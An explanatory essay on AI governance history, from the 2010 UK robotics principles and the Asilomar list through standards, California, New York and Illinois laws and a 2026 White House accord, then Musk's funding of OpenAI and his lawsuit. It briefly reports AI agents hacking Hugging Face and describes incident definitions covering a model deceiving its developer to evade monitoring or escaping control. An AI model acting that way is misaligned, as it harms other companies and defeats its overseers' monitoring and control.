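In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and one for arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics at a hotel in the New Forest. Winfield (2010), a roboticist who blogged from the retreat, put the number of people there at about 25. Edwards (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, lists the fields they came from, which included industry, journalism, performance, philosophy and her own subject, law. Winfield had always insisted that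 Asimov's laws had no value whatsoever. He changed his mind when the group, starting from them, managed to draft five rules of its own:

1. Designers should not make robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. People, not robots, are responsible for what robots do, and robots should operate within existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure.
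4. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

According to its commentary, the group deleted a phrase that would have gone further than existing law by letting owners build "self defence" into a robot. It found the fourth rule the hardest to word. A robot toy can be good company for somebody who can't keep a pet, but its manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them. The group wanted users to be able to look behind the illusion, perhaps through a bar code or a public database.

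The fifth rule is the easiest to check. The group thought robots should be treated like cars, which must each have a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like dogs, whose owners don't have to register. An injured person could then look up a name in the register, even if a court later divided the blame between the designer and the user. The first rule is much weaker than it sounds because it exempts the armed forces, the main customers for robot weapons.

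The research council published the rules online in 2011. Nobody had to sign them or report whether they followed them, and the drafters described them as a living document rather than hard-and-fast laws. The drafters also worried about their reputation, and in one of seven messages to fellow roboticists they warned that bad practice could leave them like scientists working on genetically modified crops, whose statements in the press no longer carried weight. In another they promised to contact journalists who published mistaken stories.

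The rules did have some influence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited them in their 2015 research priorities, and Boden and colleagues report that the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. In a 2023 update to *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, instead recommends the AI principles that China and 49 other countries accepted in 2019 through the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Those principles have government backing but, like the earlier rules, create no legal duties for developers.

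### Twenty-three principles at Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second conference at Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January 2017, with more than 100 guests. The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they produced their list:

1. They read reports on AI's opportunities and dangers and collected a long list of opinions about how to manage it.
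2. They merged opinions that overlapped and rewrote them as principles.
3. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list significantly.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the list, added principles and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. All the guests then said which versions they supported.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the conference participants. Five concern research, including its funding, its culture and avoiding races between developers. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, human control, shared prosperity and being able to find out why a system caused harm. The last five concern the longer term. Under these, systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and superintelligence should serve all of humanity.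 The 2015 open letter had not mentioned superintelligence or extinction, so by 2017 the organisers could get mainstream researchers to agree to stronger language about the distant future.

The 90 percent rule still favoured mild wording. Suppose 100 guests vote on two versions of a principle. Twenty object to the first, under which developers should delay a release until a competitor has checked it, and five object to the second, under which developers should cooperate. Only the second passes, even though 80 guests wanted the first.

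Signatories could also interpret the same principle differently. Under principle 19, "Capability Caution", researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed, told FLI that he agreed as a scientist but was bothered by the principle because he thought it hinted that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, said researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

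FLI's page shows an early count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other signatories. The total has since reached 5,720, about half the number who signed the 2015 letter, and includes 1,797 researchers. The signatories include Musk, Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun.

Signing the principles committed nobody to any particular action. FLI cited them in its call for the 2018 grant round, and in August 2018 California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing them. Governments have made little progress on principle 18, that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". FLI reported in September 2026 that ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement.

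### Promises by companies

In September 2016, a few months before Asilomar, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. Its first chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had set up the AAAI panel in 2008, and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. The companies agreed on eight tenets, including commitments to make AI robust and reliable and to oppose uses that would violate human rights. They also said the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

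The founders gave half the board seats to people from outside the companies, and the Partnership later admitted universities and campaign groups. Members promised to "endeavor" to uphold the tenets, but the founders set up no inspections to check. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its corporate members. The Partnership's practical work has been more useful than its tenets. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a searchable public collection of reports of harm from AI systems.

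OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after about two years of comments from people inside and outside the organisation. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It commits OpenAI to spreading the benefits of AGI widely, doing safety research, staying at the forefront of AI and cooperating with other institutions. Musk later sued over whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

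Most of the Charter is as general as the Asilomar list, but it makes one specific promise about competition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. Few companies have promised in writing to stop competing when they might still win. The promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

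### How standards bodies work

Standards take longer to write than principles because engineers have to be able to follow them. In April 2016 the IEEE, an international association of engineers, started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. It published a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment that December, a second draft a year later and a finished edition in 2019. Two people from early AI safety organisations, MIRI's Malo Bourgon and FLI's Richard Mallah, led the committee that wrote the first draft's chapter on general AI and superintelligence.

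*Ethically Aligned Design* is a collection of principles and recommendations. The IEEE also began a series of technical standards, numbered from 7000, to turn some of its concerns into procedures. Volunteers in open working groups draft an IEEE standard, and a wider group then votes on it. For the standard to pass, at least 75 percent of the voters must return ballots, and at least 75 percent of the yes or no votes must be yes.

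IEEE 7001 turned the principle of transparency into requirements that can be checked. Winfield, who chaired its working group, had also helped draft the UK rules. In the fourth of those rules, he and his colleagues had written only that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. IEEE 7001 sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. At a low level, a user gets clear written information about how a robot works. At a middle level, they can ask the robot why it just did something, and at a higher one, what it would do in another situation. A hospital could require a certain level when buying a care robot, and its staff could test whether the robot meets it.

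The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up a joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies. A draft standard normally passes if two-thirds of the voting members that take part in the committee's work approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

The committee's most widely used standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. A company that follows it has to write an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct any faults it finds. An outside certification body can then inspect the company and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

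### Following one principle from Asilomar to the law

Principle 5 from Asilomar, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." In January 2017 the field had no agreed safety standards for advanced AI, so someone who saw colleagues skip a test could complain but could not have shown that they had broken the principle.

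OpenAI's Charter addressed the worry about races with a promise to stop competing with any laboratory that shared its values, cared enough about safety and was likely to build artificial general intelligence within two years. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but they would struggle to tell whether it should have, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival meets these conditions and the rival would probably keep much of the evidence secret. At most, a few people with inside knowledge of both companies could detect a breach, and even they could disagree in good faith.

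An auditor can check a company's records against a technical standard. Suppose a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 requires its staff to test each new model for two weeks. If they test one for only two days because a competitor is about to release something, the auditor may notice the missing records. But the company could change its rule to two days, document its reasons and still pass. Auditors also inspect one company at a time, so they would struggle to notice that five competitors are all shortening their tests in response to one another.

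California made part of this enforceable through a law called SB 53. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. If the company in the example has published a promise to test for two weeks, it now breaks the law if it secretly tests for only two days. The law would protect an employee who reported this, and anyone can compare the plan with the reports the company must publish when it releases a model.

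The company can still weaken its plan. It must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days, but the law does not rule out a competitor's progress as a justification. So companies may lower their standards together as long as they do it openly. Publicity helps a little, because rivals, journalists and legislators can see the changes and respond.

Evidence of hurried testing has come from leaked documents. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a *New York Times* report on the lead-up to the hack. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had asked for faster testing of models, and OpenAI did not carry out adequate security checks. Its staff had raised security concerns months before the hack.

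Breaches became easier to detect with each new standard, but fewer things counted as a breach. The Asilomar principle was that competitors should cooperate, whereas SB 53 requires each company to keep its own commitments. Competition law may be one reason for this difference, since companies that agree to delay their products can be accused of running a cartel.

### Vague, unenforceable and written by a few

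Critics have faulted the early lists of principles for being vague and unenforceable, and for being written by small invited groups. By 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena had found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. Many named the same values, such as transparency, fairness and responsibility, but differed on what these values meant and how to put them into practice.

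Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued the same year that AI developers had borrowed the form of medical ethics without the conditions that make it work. Doctors have a shared aim, the patient's health, a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can bar them from practising. AI developers have no such body, and the interests of their investors and customers may conflict with the public's.

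In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics affects decisions at work. They gave short descriptions of ethical decisions to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, after instructing some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists. This group's answers did not differ significantly from the others', which suggests that publishing a code is unlikely to be enough by itself. But the study measured what people said they would do after a brief reminder, so it does not rule out that a code changes a profession slowly through training and habit.

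The UK drafters had a reasonable reply to the first two criticisms. They never intended their rules as law, and in their comments on the third rule they asked industry to adopt proper standards and tests as soon as possible. A workshop in April 2016 took up the debate they had hoped to start. According to an account of the workshop published by the University of Oxford, keeping a code open to discussion in such a fast-moving field is as important as getting it right, and perhaps more so.

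FLI likewise invited public discussion of the Asilomar principles and published interviews in which signatories such as Weld disagreed with parts of them. This answers the complaint about an invited few less well, because the public could comment only after the guests had voted. The guests could speak more candidly because they met under a confidentiality agreement and FLI posted talks only with the speaker's approval. But the workers, patients and other members of the public whom AI would affect most had no vote.

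FLI's later campaigns suggest that it stopped relying on principles. In March 2023 it called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The call has more than 106,000 signatures. FLI's Max Tegmark said in February 2026 that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to act.

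### Which standards were finished and used

The standards bodies completed much of what they had started, though it took years:

| Standard | Subject | Year in its title |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards of robots | 2016, revised 2023 |
| IEEE 7010 | Effects of AI on human well-being | 2020 |
| IEEE 7000 | Handling ethical concerns during design | 2021 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | 2021 |
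| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing AI risks | 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | 2023 |
| IEEE 7003 | Bias in algorithms | 2024 |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | 2024 |

Companies have most visibly adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Big customers often ask suppliers for certificates, so companies have a commercial reason to get one. Companies that advertise compliance with the standards on transparency or fail-safe design are much harder to find, even though these standards are closer to what early safety researchers cared about. ISO also adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022.

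None of these standards is about superintelligence. A standard records practices that experts already agree on, and in these years nobody had a reliable method for controlling a machine more capable than its makers. The committee with members from MIRI and FLI could describe the problem but had no tested procedure for engineers to follow.

### Three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. One of them, Encode, had joined FLI in a 2023 open letter calling for new American AI policies, so the Asilomar organisers have at least a weak connection to the law.

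The law's main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies must publish plans that describe how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. The plans must also cover the risks of using models inside the company before release. Legislators noted that the major developers had already made such plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough.

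A company's plan must also describe its approach to national and international standards. The law doesn't name a mandatory standard, so ISO/IEC 42001 and the IEEE series remain voluntary in California.

California's SB 53 covers some of the early field's central worries. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. One such incident, loosely similar to Bostrom's treacherous turn, is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises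 catastrophic risk.

The definitions leave gaps. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and causes $10 million of damage but injures nobody, the developer may not have to report it, because the harm is far below the threshold. The developer would have to report the break-in if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way just described. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public will not see individual reports. A state office will instead publish anonymized summaries every year from January 2027.

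New York's RAISE Act originally went further. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it required a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

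MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of the act's text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now have identical requirements for plans and transparency reports. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

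Illinois revived the outside audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must pay an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models to check its compliance every year. The auditor must describe each departure from the law, and the company must then publish the report, with sensitive parts removed, and send a copy to the state (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent duty in California or New York, which suggests that New York dropped its audit requirement during the rewriting.

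| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. This is the biggest advance in the three laws, because principles and company promises had never given an outsider access to the evidence. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who might be reluctant to risk losing a client. Auditors are also supposed to follow generally accepted standards, though the profession has very little experience of auditing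 the safety of frontier models.

The fines are also small. These duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost far more. After the Hugging Face hack, campaigners and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in a California court. Duball reports that they cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Under the UK rules written in 2010, responsibility for a robot's actions likewise always lies with one or more human beings.

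None of the three laws sets a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. Each developer chooses and explains its own thresholds. The laws also do not address the Asilomar principles on sharing AI's wealth or avoiding an arms race. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, much as the UK's first rule made an exception for national security.

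According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the nearly identical state laws as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". A company that operates everywhere can comply with three similar laws more easily than with three different ones.

### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Musk's company xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Musk and Amodei, who had both signed the Asilomar principles, also signed the accord.

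*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form board committees to review the results. The accord is more specific than anything at Asilomar, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But Trump called it only "morally binding", and the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

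*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting about compliance. The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

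A government task force oversees the accord. It has told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). If a company misses a deadline, the administration can embarrass it or threaten its government business, but nobody can fine it under the accord. The signed text says it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

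The accord is public, unlike an earlier voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration agreed on that framework with leading AI companies in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), so outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken the framework's rules. In September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to make it public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

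Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, which shows that a company will sometimes hold back without a law requiring it to. But none of the steps reported from the accord involves competitors slowing down together, as the Race Avoidance principle implied they sometimes should. On the day he signed the accord, Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with no second place.

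## Why did Musk fund OpenAI, and how did that end in court?

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he did not trust Google to control the most advanced AI. He gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018 after a fight over who would run it. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. A federal court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had waited too long to bring them, without deciding whether anybody had broken a promise to him.

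### DeepMind and Google

Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) puts his stake at $5 million. In June 2014 Musk told CNBC that he had not been looking for a return and mainly wanted to keep an eye on AI, because he thought it could turn out dangerously. The stake gave him information about DeepMind but no control over it. According to Isaacson, Musk and another investor, Luke Nosek, tried unsuccessfully to raise enough money to keep the company away from Google.

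Musk particularly distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page. He has often said that Page dismissed his fears about AI and called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. The story comes mainly from Musk, but his emails show that he saw DeepMind as a threat well before he fell out with OpenAI. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a November 2015 email in which he suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He added that "action should follow belief" if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat.

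### The argument for another laboratory

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would use AI to give power to individuals, which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

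They reasoned that a company with the only superhuman AI could dominate everybody else, and its duty to shareholders would give it little reason to share. A nonprofit could publish its work, and if many people had similar AI, none of them could easily rule the others. Altman also wanted a check on the laboratory itself, and in October 2015 he suggested that he and Musk start a "Safety Board" whose approval would also be needed to release anything dangerous.

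Within a week of OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published an essay objecting to its approach, *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that sharing AI may protect people from a tyrant who owns it, but not from an AI that nobody can control. If two groups have the same published methods and the careful one spends an extra six months on safety, the careless one finishes first. Without the published methods, the careful group might have had a long enough lead to do that safety work.

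OpenAI's founders partly agreed. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, discussed the essay in an email to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should share the benefits. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it, partly for keeping its technology closed.

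Even a secretive laboratory would have added another competitor to the race. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to work more urgently because DeepMind was moving fast. By July 2017 Sutskever was telling him that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) released. OpenAI had been set up to stop one company from getting too far ahead, but it was now planning to get far ahead itself. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI could not keep up with Google but continued to publish, it might be helping Google for free.

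Google had more money and researchers than anyone, so it would have kept developing AI without OpenAI. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed Google and others to release competing products quickly. The objection that OpenAI would speed up AI development has held up well, although nobody can measure by how many months or years it did so.

### A billion dollars, announced and paid

When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it announced that backers including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion. It said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first technology chief, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told them to announce a billion and offered to cover whatever nobody else provided.

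OpenAI said in March 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was between 13 and 14 percent of the announced $1 billion. Musk's offer to fill the gap would have cost him about $900 million. The announcement set no deadline, and he stopped most of his payments during a dispute over OpenAI's future. Even so, the announcement had clearly used "committed" for money that was only hoped for.

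Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, set out Musk's payments in an order of January 2026, which appears in FindLaw's *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*. She put his donations at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. (His side had earlier claimed $44 million.)

| Payment | Period | Amount |
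|---|---|---|
| Quarterly donations of $5 million | 2016–2017 | About $25 million |
| Office rent | September 2016–September 2020 | $12.7 million |
| Total | | About $38 million |

The first amount in the table is the total minus the rent. Eight quarterly payments would have come to $40 million, so Musk must have made only about five. In August 2017 Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, told him he had withheld the latest $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes, but he kept paying the rent, and just under $10 million of his total came after he left the board.

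At first the money went through YC.org, a charity connected with Y Combinator. As OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, YC.org accepted donations on its behalf until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. After that, Musk used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. As with his grant to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he could recommend where the money went but no longer owned it. Nine years later, OpenAI's lawyers argued that this arrangement left him with no right to sue.

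### How much of the money paid for safety research?

OpenAI does not appear to have published separately how much it spent on safety in these years. In 2016 it spent about $11 million in total, including more than $7 million on staff. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses.

Sutskever's reports to Musk suggest that safety was a small part of OpenAI's work. On 12 June 2017 he sent an update with sections on computing power, the video game Dota 2, learning new games, robotics and programs that improve by playing against themselves. Christiano and colleagues released their paper on learning from human preferences the same day. Sutskever did not mention it specifically, though he may have meant to include it among "a few more cool smaller projects".

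A month later he listed four things OpenAI needed to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI": get the best results in the field every year, go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, grow from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020, and get better hardware than anyone else. All four were about building AGI. The only safety work in his progress report was a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Sutskever expected to solve that problem completely by the end of August 2017, but researchers are still working on it.

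These emails may understate the work on safety. Sutskever was writing to a donor who worried about falling behind DeepMind, so he had a reason to emphasise speed. Safety research at the time also needed much less hardware than teaching a program to play Dota. If OpenAI spent even a tenth of its $135 million in donations on safety, that was $13.5 million, twice what FLI awarded in its first grant round. And the preferences paper has influenced commercial AI more than anything FLI's first round produced. So a donor who cared only about safety might not have done badly by giving to OpenAI, but most of the donation would have paid for building more capable AI.

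### The fight over control

Musk doubted the nonprofit structure from the start. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better, although in another email that month he had proposed a pure charity. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because people there felt less urgency.

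In 2017 the founders realised they would need far more computing power than donors were likely to pay for. In July, Brockman recorded Musk as saying that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading players in one-on-one games of Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step.

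By then everyone was willing to consider a for-profit company, but they argued about who would control it. One proposal gave Musk 51.2 percent of the shares, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, and employees the rest. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the other three founders. Musk wanted four, enough to outvote them. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or more.

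In August, Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser and go-between, reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one fixed demand, an ironclad agreement that control would pass to several people after two or three years. Musk called this "very annoying". In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they pointed out that he had treated absolute control as extremely important throughout the negotiations.

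This was a serious argument about safety as well as a quarrel about power. Musk had set out to prevent Google from having sole control of AGI, and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to him. At the trial, Altman testified that Musk had said maybe he should pass control of OpenAI to his children (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). But Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Brockman was thinking about money too, and wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in his private notes that September.

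On 20 September Musk ended the talks. He told the others to start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would not fund it again until they made a firm commitment. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to Zilis, Altman said Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

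In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He proposed attaching it to Tesla, whose profits would fund it. The others refused, and he resigned from the board on 20 February. OpenAI publicly explained his departure by saying that Tesla's growing work on AI could create a conflict of interest. This concern was valid, since he had already recruited Karpathy and told a Neuralink colleague to feel free to hire from OpenAI. But he left mainly because he could not get control and thought OpenAI would fail without him.

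### What had OpenAI promised?

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors, whose returns would be capped. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. That July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with its return capped at $20 billion. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a cap of $60 billion that would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double about every four years, which helps explain why Musk called it illusory.

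Musk says he gave money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for anyone to inspect and reuse. OpenAI says it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this.

Both sides had documents that supported their case. Musk could cite OpenAI's founding papers, the assurances of late 2017 and Brockman's notes. In the founding papers, OpenAI stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and was not organised for anyone's private gain. After a meeting with Musk on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that if they became one three months later, "then it was a lie." He also thought that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

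OpenAI could answer that Musk himself registered a for-profit company on 15 September 2017 as the organization's proposed new form, and that he said "Yup" to it becoming less open. OpenAI created its for-profit 16 months after Brockman's note, not three months after. Musk had already given about $28 million by the time he left the board, so the later rent was the only contribution that assurances from late 2017 could have persuaded him to make.

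The documents are stronger evidence of a promise made in late 2017 than of a permanent condition dating from 2015. They also show that each side wanted a for-profit when it expected to be in control. In March 2018, after hearing of Altman's commercial plans, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

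### Getting to trial

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He faced an unusual legal problem because, as Fortune (2026) reported before the trial, a donor normally cannot take back a gift unless somebody lied to the donor at the time of giving.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued first that Musk could not enforce the terms of the gift, because the money belonged to Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org by the time OpenAI received it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. The funds had given to OpenAI on Musk's advice, and she thought that ruling against him on this point would leave no one to enforce the terms of many charitable gifts.

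OpenAI also argued that there was no trust to enforce. In the law of charitable trusts, a gift to a hospital for its general purposes creates no special duty, but a gift for medical research does. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to need a trial on which kind of gift Musk had made. She decided only that a reasonable jury could agree with Musk, not that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

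### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk told the jury that the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity." His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. By then the nonprofit owned about a quarter of a business that investors valued at $852 billion, a stake worth more than $200 billion on paper. The nonprofit was therefore very rich, but Musk also objected to who ran OpenAI and for what purpose. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

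AI safety played little part in the case. When Musk's lawyers asked what their expert witness, Stuart Russell, could discuss, the judge ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

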